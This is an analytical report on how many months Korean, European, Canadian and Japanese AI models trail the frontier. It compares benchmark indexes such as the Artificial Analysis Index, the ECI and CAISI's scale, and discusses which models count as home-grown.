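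Artificial Analysis replaced most of its index with harder tests two days before Mistral released the weights of Large 4. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026) reported that the preview fell from 38 points to 25, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. The finished model scored 26. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reported Mistral's claim to have the best open model built in the West. That claim held for about a month, until Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model, on 1 December. Ergo scored 38.

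### The dispute over 90%

Korea's government has promised every resident free and unlimited use of an AI service. Stan (2026), in *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*, reported in July that at least half of the service had to run on domestic models. Three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, KT and the internet company Kakao, are building it. Han (2026), in *Can AI be a public utility?*, reported that the government would provide up to 512 advanced Nvidia processors in 2026 and money for running costs in 2027.

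The service is due to open on 15 December. Before the launch the government said that it had reached 90% of the performance of foreign paid AI services. The Korean trade publication The Elec challenged this on 3 December, in an article summarised in 东方财富网's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能 实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分* (2026). The Elec used scores of 2 December on version 5.0.2 of the Artificial Analysis Index:

| Model | Developer | Score | Points behind Claude Fable 5.2 |
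|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 66 | – |
| Solar Pro 4 | Upstage | 14 | 52 |
| Mi:dm K 3.0 Pro | KT | 11 | 55 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 9 | 57 |
| K-EXAONE | LG | 8 | 58 |

The Korean scores range from 12% to 21% of Anthropic's. These are far below the government's 90%, but that figure referred to a finished service, while The Elec was describing the models underneath. Under the rules, at least 50% of each group's usage must come from its own Korean models and at least another 30% from those of other Korean companies. Foreign models can therefore handle up to 20% of the work, though public money does not pay for it. If they handled the hardest requests, the service could do better than any of the Korean models alone.

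The tests also differ from what most people will ask of a free chatbot. A model can fail nearly all the long, specialised tasks in version 5 of the index and still draft a letter or explain a tax form almost as well as the best models. Solar Pro 4 scored two-thirds as high as the leading model on easier tests in August, and the ratio could well be 90% on a set of everyday questions.

Nobody outside the government can check whether it is 90% on such questions without knowing which foreign services and tests were used and how much of the evaluation foreign models did. An industry source told The Elec that the government should disclose these details. The Elec's scores do not disprove the 90% figure, but they rule out the broader reading that Korean models have nearly caught up with foreign ones.

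Unlimited free access for a whole population would also be expensive to provide with models that need more computation to give worse answers. Solar Pro 4 took an average of 50 minutes to finish a task in the index, against 6.8 minutes for comparable models. KT's model, released in November, produced 314 million tokens during testing, almost four times the median of its group, but scored 20 points below that group's median. Artificial Analysis' *Unabhängige Analyse von KI* gives Nanbeige4.3-33B, a small Chinese model released in the autumn, 20 points, six more than Solar Pro 4.

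Motif 3 was not on the December list. Its 47 points come from version 4.1.1, so they cannot settle the argument in either direction.

### A second Korean programme

The day before Artificial Analysis announced Korea's third place, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the cabinet that the national project could not continue in its existing form. The government had made companies compete because it had so few processors to distribute. Korean models had 300 to 750 billion parameters, while the largest foreign ones had several trillion. Bae promised more processors and data in 2027 to attempt a top-tier model.

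Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reported that Korea then planned a separate frontier programme, to begin in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion). The existing project will continue, and its two finalists will be chosen in February.

The ministry now measures the national project's lag against a different set of models. The project's original 95% target referred to the world's leading models, but in October 2026 Bae described its aim as bringing Korean models closer to the open-weight models in use around the world, the best of which are Chinese. The new programme took on the goal of building a frontier model. Officials cited the arrival of Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a sign of how quickly the leaders were moving, and Bae gave cybersecurity as one reason for needing a frontier model.

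Two academics doubted that both tracks made sense. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expected companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model if it succeeded, leaving little use for the other. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University noted that the first project had also aimed to build a frontier model, and asked the government to specify its goal and deadline, because next year's frontier will be different from today's. If the new programme took a year to match the best model of December 2026, it would do so in March 2028, 15 months late.

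### Where each place stood in December 2026

No single version of the index covers the best model from every place, so the December lags have to be assembled from separate estimates. The lags for Mistral Large 4 and Motif 3 are their earlier estimates plus the time that has passed since, because neither Europe nor Korea is known to have released a better model.

Solar Pro 4's lag has to be estimated separately and is probably between 12 and 20 months. The lower bound assumes that GPT-5.2 had passed Solar Pro 4's score of 42 by December 2025, which is likely. The upper bound comes from a comparison with Mistral Medium 3.5. Solar Pro 4 scored higher on the harder version 4.1.1 than Mistral Medium 3.5 did on the easier version 4.0, so it was probably at least level with the frontier of the end of March 2025.

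Canada's figure is based on Command A+, which Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* still listed in mid-November. It scored two points below Mistral Medium 3.5 in June, and the frontier had passed that score 20 months before December.

Japan's lag is known only as a minimum. In October, Artificial Analysis ranked Mistral Large 4 above every other model from outside the United States and China, so any Japanese model it had tested was further behind. This report does not count Sakana AI's Fugu Ultra as home-grown, because it relies on American models.

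| Place | Best model | Latest score | Months behind frontier | Months behind China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | Mistral Large 4 | 26 (version 5.0.1) | 9 to 12 | 5 to 10 |
| Korea | Motif 3 | 47 (version 4.1.1) | 10 to 12 | 6 to 10 |
| Korea without Motif | Solar Pro 4 | 14 (version 5.0.2) | 12 to 20 | 8 to 16 |
| Canada | Command A+ | 37.2 (version 4.0) | 20 or more | 16 or more |
| Japan | None with a comparable score | – | More than 9 | More than 5 |

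*Lags on 5 December 2026, rounded to whole months. They are this report's own estimates and assume that the ECI and the Artificial Analysis Index rank these models in a similar order. The frontier model on that date was Claude Fable 5.2, with 66 points on version 5.0.2.*

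## Which models count as Korean, Japanese, Canadian or European

The December 2026 lags exclude Google DeepMind's Gemini models, although DeepMind is based in London, and Fugu Ultra, although its developer, Sakana AI, is Japanese. These two exclusions affect the results more than any choice of formula. Counting Gemini as European would give Europe the highest-scoring model in the world at the start of December 2025, and counting Fugu Ultra as Japanese would put Japan roughly level with the frontier in June 2026.

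A model's nationality can depend on:

- the developer's base, meaning the country where it has its headquarters
- the developer's ownership, meaning the country of whoever controls it
- training, meaning the country where a developer trained the main weights from scratch

These rules give the same result for most models. They can give different results when a laboratory has a foreign owner, when a model starts from foreign weights or includes a borrowed component, or when a system calls other companies' models.

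### Google DeepMind

Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its own Californian research group in 2023. Epoch AI's data lists Gemini as both American and British, but lists two earlier DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, as British only, although Google already owned DeepMind when they came out. The labels therefore seem to follow where a laboratory works rather than who owns it.

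Gemini 3 Pro, which has both tags, has the highest score in these data, 153.99. Epoch AI's finding that the frontier has always been American therefore holds only if models with both tags count as American.

The table applies the daily rule to these data. The calculations are this report's own.

| Date | Best Gemini model | Europe's lag with Gemini | Europe's lag without Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
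| 7 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March version) | 0.7 | 7.8 |
| 17 November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) | 5.3 | 14.2 |
| 1 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0 | 14.6 |

*Lags in months.*

From 12 September 2024 to the end of 2025, Europe's lag averaged less than two months with Gemini and about nine without it.

Whether to count Gemini as European depends on the purpose. In a study of where skilled researchers work, there is good reason to credit Britain with part of it. But a government may want to know which models it could still use after an American order like the one that shut off Anthropic's models in June 2026. Google's parent company is American and would have to obey such an order. Much of the interest in the lag comes from worries about access, so the other sections treat Gemini as American.

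### Models built on foreign weights

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so many Japanese developers start from weights that a foreign company has published. They then continue pretraining on Japanese text or only fine-tune the model. A university-led team in Tokyo built its Swallow models this way. *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue* (2026) describes versions built on Meta's Llama 3.1, Google's Gemma 2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and *FrameBench* (2026) lists others built on Alibaba's Qwen3.

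The score of such a model mostly reflects the foreign original, plus or minus whatever the further training changed. *JOR-Bench* (2026) measured that change by comparing Swallow with Qwen3 at equal sizes. The test used word problems from operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating resources. Averaged over five sets of problems, Swallow did worse in both languages:

| Model size | Problems in English | Problems in Japanese |
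|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | −18.7 | −23.5 |
| 32 billion parameters | −13.7 | −7.4 |

*Swallow's accuracy minus Qwen3's, in percentage points.*

The larger Swallow model beat Qwen3 by 16 points in English and 26 in Japanese on OptMATH, a set of hard optimisation problems, a large gain that the averages don't show. Some of the losses may come from tuning rather than from the Japanese text, because the Swallow team started from Qwen3's untuned base version and did its own tuning. Even so, it isn't safe to assume that an adapted model is as good as its original.

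Rakuten's models are harder to classify. Its 7-billion-parameter model of 2024 openly used the weights of Mistral 7B. According to NVIDIA, Rakuten enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 48,000 word fragments to process Japanese more efficiently. In March 2026 the company released Rakuten AI 3.0, which it called Japan's largest high-performance AI model. A government programme paid part of the training cost. In the announcement, Rakuten credits "the best from the open source community" but does not name a base model (Rakuten, 2026).

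RakutenAI-3.0 appears to be based on DeepSeek-V3. Rakuten's model card lists 671 billion parameters in total, with 37 billion active at a time, the same as DeepSeek-V3. *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, rakuten-junliu's page for a compressed copy of the model, lists its architecture as DeepSeek-V3. The technology blog KOCPC reported that developers found DeepSeek-V3 named in the configuration file within a day of the release, and that the number and width of the layers also matched. The blog accused Rakuten of removing DeepSeek's licence.

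Rakuten most likely started from DeepSeek's weights. Training a model of this size from scratch would have been a rare achievement for a Japanese company, and the announcement does not mention it. The shared architecture alone is not proof, because a developer can copy a published design and train it from scratch. Both sets of weights are public, so comparing them could settle the question.

If Rakuten AI 3.0 was as good as DeepSeek-V3, Japan was 14.9 months behind the frontier on the day of the release. DeepSeek-V3 had come out nine days after the frontier passed its level, and the rest of that lag is the time between DeepSeek's release and Rakuten's. The lag is therefore very weak evidence of how well Japanese developers can train a model. On the same assumption, it had grown to 23.6 months by 5 December 2026.

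Rakuten compared its model only with others that specialise in Japanese. Judging by their names, at least two of those, GPT-OSS-Swallow-120B and ABEJA-QwQ32b, were also built from foreign weights (OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's QwQ). If the Swallow model is as good as OpenAI's original, counting it as Japanese gives the same lag of 23.6 months.

Europe's record depends much less on other developers' weights, because Mistral trained its recent flagships from scratch. The main exception is Stable Beluga 2, the tuned version of Llama 2. Epoch AI lists it as British, so it held the European record from July to December 2023. The tuning added only about three points to Llama 2's score of 113.5.

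### Naver's borrowed encoders

Korea needed a precise definition of a Korean model because public money depended on it. The national project was meant to produce a model that Korean organisations could train, modify and run without relying on a foreign laboratory. Naver Cloud entered a language model that used image and sound encoders from Alibaba's Qwen family. These encoders are separate neural networks that turn pictures and recordings into lists of numbers for the language model to process.

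According to *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), the original plan was to drop one team after the first round. NC AI finished last, but the government also disqualified Naver. Its rule allowed teams to use foreign architectures but required them to train every component, even auxiliary ones, from newly initialised weights. Kan and colleagues report that the government settled on this rule only after the teams had submitted their models.

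Naver said it had already developed its own encoders and could swap them in for Alibaba's at any time. Kan and colleagues add in Naver's defence that the encoders are separate from the main language model, and that the government had been unclear about what teams could borrow. The government refused to reinstate Naver and held an extra competition for the vacant place, which Motif won.

The rule suits a project that wants Korean companies to be able to build every part of a model. It is a poor rule for measuring the lag. Replacing the image and sound encoders would not have changed Naver's results on text-only tests, because text questions don't pass through them. Korea's lag would also stay the same if Naver's model counted as foreign, because a small Motif model had scored slightly higher in December 2025.

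The Korean rule would have larger effects if applied elsewhere. It would exclude Rakuten AI 3.0 if Rakuten used DeepSeek's weights, but allow it if Rakuten copied only the design. It would also exclude Upstage's 2023 model Solar 10.7B, which started from Mistral 7B.

### How Fugu Ultra works

Fugu Ultra is a language model that distributes work among other companies' models. In June 2026, the model's pool included Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026).

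For each request, Fugu Ultra writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step contains an instruction, the number of the model that should carry it out, and the earlier results that model may read. The steps can run one after another, or several models can work on a problem separately before another combines their answers. The user receives a single answer, as if from one model.

To build Fugu Ultra, Sakana trained an existing language model by reinforcement learning. A plan scored 0 if the software could not read it, 0.5 if it was readable but led to a wrong answer, and 1 if it led to the right answer. Fugu Ultra thus learned which models are good at which tasks. On one broad exam, it sent most mathematics questions to GPT-5.5 and most chemistry and biology questions to Gemini.

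| Test | Fugu Ultra | Best single model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 73.7 | 69.2 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 82.1 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 50.0 | 49.8 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Long Context Reasoning (long documents) | 73.3 | 74.3 (GPT-5.5) |

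On the 11 tests Sakana reports, Fugu Ultra beat the best single model on seven, tied on one and lost on three, and its average margin was 1.5 points. That margin is a fair measure of what Sakana added, although it is approximate because most of the other models' scores come from their own developers. In an experiment on automated AI research, Fugu Ultra's average lead over the next-best model was smaller than the variation between its own runs.

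Fugu-Ultra's score rises when American laboratories release better models. Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reports gains of up to 7.9 points after an upgrade to the latest frontier models. In June, the largest margin over a single model was 4.7 points.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in late June 2026 that China and Japan had gained on the American frontier faster than intelligence agencies had expected. Its only Japanese example was Sakana's Fugu Ultra. Axios explained that the system uses American laboratories' work as interchangeable infrastructure, and it attributed the performance claims to Sakana. The report was right in the sense that customers could buy near-frontier answers from a Japanese company, but no Japanese developer had trained a comparable model of its own.

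Sakana advertised Fugu Ultra as offering frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". This is partly true, because the system can switch to another model if one company withdraws its own, and Anthropic's restricted models were never in the pool. An order covering all American models would be a much bigger problem. The current product page, Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*, says version 2.0 combines open and specialised models and does not rely on any individual proprietary one. The page reports that version 2.0 had the best or joint-best score on five of eight tests, including one that Sakana designed. The best way to check this independence would be to test the system with every closed American model removed from the pool.

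### A merger and a possible move

Cohere's agreement to take over Aleph Alpha, announced in April 2026, does not change how far Canada or Europe trails the frontier. Cohere's shareholders will receive about 90% of the combined company, according to The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin*. BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany’s Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play* reported that the combined company will keep Cohere's name and chief executive and have its global headquarters in Toronto. Aleph Alpha no longer trains large models, so Canada gains no leading model from the deal.

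Cohere's ownership may still shift towards Germany. Sacra names the German retailer Schwarz Group as lead investor in the funding round Cohere announced on 29 October, in which the Canadian government is also investing. If German investors gained control and Cohere therefore counted as European, Europe's lag would stay the same because Mistral's best model is ahead of Cohere's, but Canada would have no developer left in the comparison.

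A move abroad by Motif would matter more. Kan and colleagues warn that the company may have to leave Korea to find money and computing power, now that it has lost its place in the national project, though Motif has announced no such plan. If it left and Motif 3 no longer counted as Korean, Upstage's Solar Pro 4 would become Korea's best model, and the December lag would rise from 10–12 months to 12–20 months. Under the training rule, Motif 3 would remain Korean and only the company's later models would count elsewhere.

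### The lag under each rule

| Place | Developer's base | Ownership | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, December 2025 | 0 (Gemini 3 Pro) | About 11.5 (Mistral Large 3) | 0 or about 11.5, depending on whether Gemini's training counts as British |
| Korea, December 2026 | 10 to 12 (Motif 3) | 10 to 12 | 10 to 12 |
| Canada, December 2026 | 20 or more (Command A+) | 20 or more | 20 or more |
| Japan, June 2026, with Fugu Ultra | About 0 | About 0 | Does not count as Japanese |
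| Japan, December 2026, with Rakuten AI 3.0 | About 24 | About 24 | Probably does not count as Japanese |
| Japan, December 2026, home-grown models only | More than 9 | More than 9 | More than 9 |

*Months behind the frontier, by this report's own estimates. The ownership column assumes that no foreign investor controls Mistral, Motif, Cohere, Sakana or Rakuten. The figure for Rakuten AI 3.0 assumes that it is as good as DeepSeek-V3.*

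The base rule is the easiest to apply, but it gives Europe and Japan credit for work that depends on American companies. When measuring lags in the other sections, this report therefore places Gemini by its parent company's headquarters and counts only home-grown weights for Japan. These choices come closest to showing what each place could still build and run if foreign companies stopped cooperating.

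## How the choice of index changes the lag

The lags for Korea and Canada are based mainly on the Artificial Analysis Index and most of those for Europe on the ECI, so part of the difference in lag between two places may come from the index used. Chinese models have scores on both, and in 2026 four leading ones were at least three months further behind the frontier on the ECI than on the Artificial Analysis Index.

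### Kimi K3 on two indexes

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the testing firm Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which is programming the parts of software that users see. Until then, estimates that China was six to 12 months behind had reassured American policymakers.

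scaling01 applied the same rules to Kimi K3 on both indexes:

| Index | Range | Interpolated | Trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Index | 1.2 to 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 | 5.3 | 6.1 |

*Lag of Kimi K3 behind the American frontier, in months.*

On the Artificial Analysis Index, Kimi K3 scored above Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier, and below Claude Fable 5. On the ECI, it scored below Opus 4.8 and between two OpenAI models from February and March. If the trend lines are extended, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis Index but never do on the ECI.

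One cause is the choice of tests. Version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Index, in use that July, gave 58% of its weight to coding and agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. scaling01 objects that people chose these weights by hand and that most of the coding problems are short. Kimi K3 was strongest in coding and agent tasks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

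The indexes also treat difficulty differently. The Artificial Analysis Index adds up percentages, so ten points on a test that most strong models nearly solve count as much as ten points on an equally weighted test that almost all of them do poorly on. The ECI estimates each test's difficulty from the results and accounts for it.

scaling01's third cause, that the Artificial Analysis Index cannot go above 100, matters less than it seems. A ceiling squeezes high scores together, which distorts trend lines and interpolation. But the range depends only on which American models score just above and just below Kimi K3, and squeezing the scores does not change their order. The gap between 1.2–1.6 months and 4.4–5.3 months must therefore come from the tests and how each index combines them.

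In a further calculation that supports this, scaling01 corrected for the ceiling and then used Kimi K3's Artificial Analysis score to predict its ECI. The prediction was 158.3, while the first direct estimate was 155.5. At 14 points a year, the 2.8-point difference equals 2.4 months, most of the gap between the two trend-line lags. Epoch AI's later score of 157.3 reduces the difference to one point, so some of the disagreement probably arose because few results were available in the first days.

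### DeepSeek V4 and the US government's estimate

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, had evaluated another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own test results suggested a lag of about two months.

CAISI's method is a relative of the ECI's, with a simpler equation:

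probability that a model solves a task = 1 / (1 + e^(−(capability − difficulty)))

The ECI estimates one difficulty for each benchmark, whereas CAISI estimates one for each task. CAISI's equation has no slope, so a given improvement in capability raises the odds of success by the same factor on every task. CAISI fitted the equation to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, and drew trend lines through the leading American and Chinese models. Like Artificial Analysis, it also set some weights by hand, giving each of five fields a fifth of the total and weighting the benchmarks within a field equally.

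On the resulting scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. If DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

The equal weights matter because DeepSeek V4 did much better in some fields than in others:

| Field | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
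|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 98% | 94% | 96% |
| Natural sciences | 88% | 82% | 82% |
| Software engineering | 80% | 70% | 59% |
| Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Cybersecurity | 71% | 46% | 32% |

*Averages of CAISI's results within each field, calculated for this report. CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4's cybersecurity score from a sample of the tasks.*

An index of only mathematics and science would have put DeepSeek V4 level with Opus 4.6, which was less than three months old. The other three fields account for most of the eight-month lag. CAISI could have produced a longer lag by choosing tests that DeepSeek V4 did badly on, but it says it committed to its tests before seeing the results.

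The ECI supports CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 is similar to GPT-5. Epoch AI gave DeepSeek V4 a score of 149.7 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Counting from GPT-5's release gives a lag of 8.5 months. Epoch AI's daily rule treats scores within one point as equal, so the count starts only when Gemini 3 Pro moved the frontier beyond both models in November 2025, giving a lag of 5.2 months. On version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Index, yaroslavvb found a lag of only 2.2 months.

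The same pattern appears in the other leading Chinese models of 2026:

| Model | Release | Artificial Analysis Index | ECI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April | 2.2 | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 19 May | 2.9 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 3.4 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 1.2 | 4.4 | 3.2 |

*Months since the frontier first passed each model's score, without a tolerance. The ECI lags for the first three models, and Qwen3.7 Max's lag on the Artificial Analysis Index, are this report's own calculations.*

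The one-point tolerance shortens the ECI lags of the first three models to between five and just over six months, still two to three months longer than their lags on the Artificial Analysis Index.

### Applying the comparison to Korea, France and Canada

The ECI has no scores for Korean or Canadian models, so the two indexes can be compared directly only for France. Only one recent French flagship, Mistral Medium 3.5, has a score on both, with 39.2 on the Artificial Analysis Index and 142.5 on the ECI. It scored well below DeepSeek V4 Pro on both. On the ECI, Mistral's model was 12 to 13 months behind the frontier at its release. On the Artificial Analysis Index, it was at least four months behind, because Gemini 3 Pro had scored 48 in November 2025. That minimum is too low to show whether the two indexes disagree about the lag.

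The Chinese results suggest a rough correction for Korea. If using the ECI would also add about three months to the Korean lag, Motif 3 was nine to eleven months behind the frontier in August 2026 rather than six to eight.

Korean models may look better on the Artificial Analysis Index than on other indexes, because it counted towards the results of Korea's national project and every team therefore had an incentive to do well on its tests. A ministry official told 서 that the government was also checking whether any model was tuned too closely to those tests, but nobody has shown that Motif's was.

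In June 2026, only about three points separated Korea, Europe and Canada, in that order, so a different selection of tests could also easily have put Canada ahead of Korea. A change of tests that month removed a gap of similar size between two Chinese models. In MEO Advisors' copy of the index from 7 June, MiniMax M3 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 54.7 points to 51.5. Nine days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave both 44 points on version 4.1 of the index.

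### Five Korean scores on five versions

Anyone who collects the reported scores of the best Korean models gets a series that makes no sense:

| Date | Version | Model | Score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2.0 | EXAONE 4.0 | 62 | 73 |
| December 2025 | 3.0 | Motif's 12.7-billion-parameter model | 45 | 73 |
| Early 2026 | 4.0 | K-EXAONE | 32 | 51 |
| August 2026 | 4.1.1 | Motif 3 | 47 | 63 |
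| December 2026 | 5.0.2 | Solar Pro 4 | 14 | 66 |

The figures for Korean AI halved within months, recovered by the summer and then fell sharply, but Artificial Analysis had changed the tests each time, so they do not show a trend in ability. The last row also depends on which models it had tested, because Motif 3 has no score on version 5.

Early versions of the Artificial Analysis index relied on exam questions, while later ones increasingly use long practical tasks. Version 4.0 dropped a broad multiple-choice exam, a competition-mathematics test and a set of programming puzzles. According to VentureBeat, Artificial Analysis wanted to restore room for scores to rise. By version 5.0, it had removed or revised all ten tests in version 4.0.

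Artificial Analysis used ten versions of the index in 2026, four of them introduced in September. When it announced version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) said that it had held back changes to keep the index stable, but that the frontier was moving too quickly to wait for version 5. This defence is reasonable, because an index that kept its old tests would soon have been unable to separate the best models. Frequent changes suit a customer choosing between today's models, but they leave a researcher with a series of short records that cannot be joined into a longer one.

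### Scoring old models again

Applying the newest version of the index to models of every date makes their scores comparable, but it gives early models such as Upstage's Solar Mini noisy scores.

This noise also tends to lengthen the measured lag, because yaroslavvb counts from the earliest closed model to reach the follower's level. If one old model out of dozens scores a few points too high by chance, the count starts from its release date. A model that scores too low has less effect, because another from about the same time can take its place.

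This may explain the widest gap in yaroslavvb's data, 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. The calculation matches DeepSeek V3 with Claude 3 Opus, released in early March 2024. On the ECI, DeepSeek V3 scored six points higher than Claude 3 Opus and trailed the frontier by less than four months, so the Artificial Analysis Index gives the longer lag for this older model.

Re-scoring is more reliable for recent models, whose scores are far from the bottom of the scale, and it suggests a shorter lag for Korea. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released on 17 February 2026, was the first closed model in yaroslavvb's data to match DeepSeek V4 Pro's 44 points. GPT-5.4, released on 5 March, scored at least 51. The frontier therefore passed Motif 3's 47 points between those dates, so Motif 3 was 5.3 to 5.8 months behind on 13 August.

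The earlier estimate of six to eight months assumed that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Codex lost no more than about six points when version 4.1 arrived. That assumption may be wrong, because DeepSeek V4 Pro lost more than seven points and MiniMax M3 more than ten. The shorter estimate holds only if yaroslavvb's data include new scores for those two OpenAI models. If they do, Korea's lag in December 2026 was nine to ten months on this index instead of ten to twelve. The upper estimate for Mistral Large 4, which depends on the one for Motif 3, would also fall to just under ten months.

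Re-scoring also takes time and money. On 2 November 2026, shortly after version 5.0 of the index appeared, Raschka found total scores on it for only 15 of the 87 models in his gallery that had a page on Artificial Analysis' site.

### Models that nobody has scored

A strong new model reduces a country's measured lag only if an index includes it. This is the main problem for Japan, because neither index scores a recent home-grown flagship. Japan's lag of "more than nine months" in December 2026 is a minimum inferred from a ranking, and the true figure could be ten months or thirty.

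Scores are not missing at random, because Epoch AI gives priority to leading models from the main laboratories, although it also looks for the best models from countries other than the United States. The absence of Japanese models is therefore weak evidence that they are not near the frontier, but it does not show how far behind they are.

Governments can influence which models get tested. Korea's science ministry asked Artificial Analysis to test all four models in the second round of the national project, so even the weakest, LG's, has a score. A comparison between Korea and Japan on this index therefore partly reflects which government asked for tests.

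A model can also have some results but too few for an index. Epoch AI requires results on at least four benchmarks for an ECI score, so it lists Cohere's Command R+ and Mistral's Magistral Medium without one. Researchers would learn more about Japan's and Canada's lags by testing each country's best current models on four suitable benchmarks than by refining the formulas.

A published score is uncertain when it rests on little evidence. The 90% interval for the first Mistral Large runs from 114.9 to 128.2, while the interval for Claude 3 Opus, released a week later, is little more than half as wide. CAISI later estimated Kimi K3's cybersecurity ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. If a model solves half of 41 tasks, chance alone gives the result a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

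### Rank, percentage and months

A government announcing progress can choose between three ways of describing the same gap. Mistral's record during 2026 shows how much the choice matters:

| Measure | June, Mistral Medium 3.5 | October, Mistral Large 4 preview | December, Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank among scored models from outside the US and China | Second | First | First |
| Percentage of the top score | 64% | 66% | 39% |
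| Months behind the frontier | About 14 | 7 to 10 | 9 to 12 |

*The percentages use the version of the Artificial Analysis Index in force at each date. The lags are the estimates made earlier in this report.*

Between June and December, the rank improved slightly, the percentage fell by more than a third and the lag shortened by at least two months. A minister could accurately report success, failure or modest progress, depending on which measure they chose.

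A model's rank depends on its competitors. Mistral Large 4 could stay first for years, however far the frontier moved, if no one in Korea, Japan or Canada released a better model. Rank also depends on which models are listed. The preview ranked first among models from outside the two leading countries, but 64th among all 225 entries.

A follower's score as a percentage of the top score depends on how hard the test is. Suppose a follower is ten ECI points behind the frontier, and ten points multiply the odds of success on a test by eight, as they do on ARC-AGI. On a test easy enough for the frontier model to score 95%, the follower scores about 70%, or roughly three-quarters of the top score. On a harder test of the same kind, where the frontier model scores 50%, the follower scores 11%, less than a quarter of the top score. The lag is about eight and a half months in both cases, at 14 ECI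 points a year.

The Korean scores changed in much the same way. Solar Pro 4 fell from 67% of the top score in August to 21% in December, after Artificial Analysis introduced harder tests. The frontier also improved over those months, but most of the fall could come from the harder tests.

Measuring the lag in months avoids this problem as long as the follower and the earlier frontier models were scored on the same tests. But it requires dated scores for a year or more of American models, while a percentage requires only two numbers. This may be why officials and journalists use percentages so often.

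### Everyday usefulness or general ability

Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its index has limitations and may not suit every purpose, but considers it more useful than any other measure for comparing language models. Even scaling01, who argues against using the index to measure general ability, accepts that its rankings match users' experience well because it concentrates on tasks with economic value. All models on a given version take the same main set of tests under the same conditions. Version 4.2 is also harder to game, because 40% of its weight is on unpublished questions or answers, up from 20% in version 4.1.

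Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test because the index is meant to capture a broad ability that helps with many tasks. The index's strengths are that its scale covers several years and its weights come from the data. Some of the scores come from developers, who may publish only their best results. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad scores.

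The better index depends on a government's goal. For a public service that drafts letters and handles forms, the Artificial Analysis Index is more relevant because it tests work closer to this, and it gives the shorter lag. For a programme to build a frontier model, the ECI is the better guide, because a model can match last spring's frontier at office tasks and still be far behind it in mathematics or science. Judged by the ECI, a Korean or Canadian lag taken from the Artificial Analysis Index is probably two or three months too short.

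## Private tests, national-language tests and user trials

In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to six months on benchmarks with published questions and by eight to ten months on private benchmarks. The lags estimated for Korean and European models come from indexes that mix the two kinds of test, so they may also be too short. Even in a large Korean-language evaluation reported in October, foreign models came first in all seven parts.

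### Why private tests give a longer lag

A developer can raise its score on a public benchmark without making its model generally more capable. The questions may end up in the model's training data, or the developer may train on very similar problems and keep adjusting the model until the score rises. This is much harder with a private benchmark, because only its owner has the questions.

Both ranges come from a study of 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. It divides the scale of each benchmark into thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measures how long each one separated the two groups:

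gap = (date the first open-weight model crossed the threshold) − (date the first closed model crossed it)

For example, o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 crossed some of them on 20 January 2025, so each of those gaps lasted 4.3 months. The study counts a pair of models only once per benchmark, even if they are paired at several thresholds. This produced about 110 measurements, each dated to the day the gap closed. The study leaves out thresholds that no open-weight model has reached, which keeps the latest figure comparable with earlier ones.

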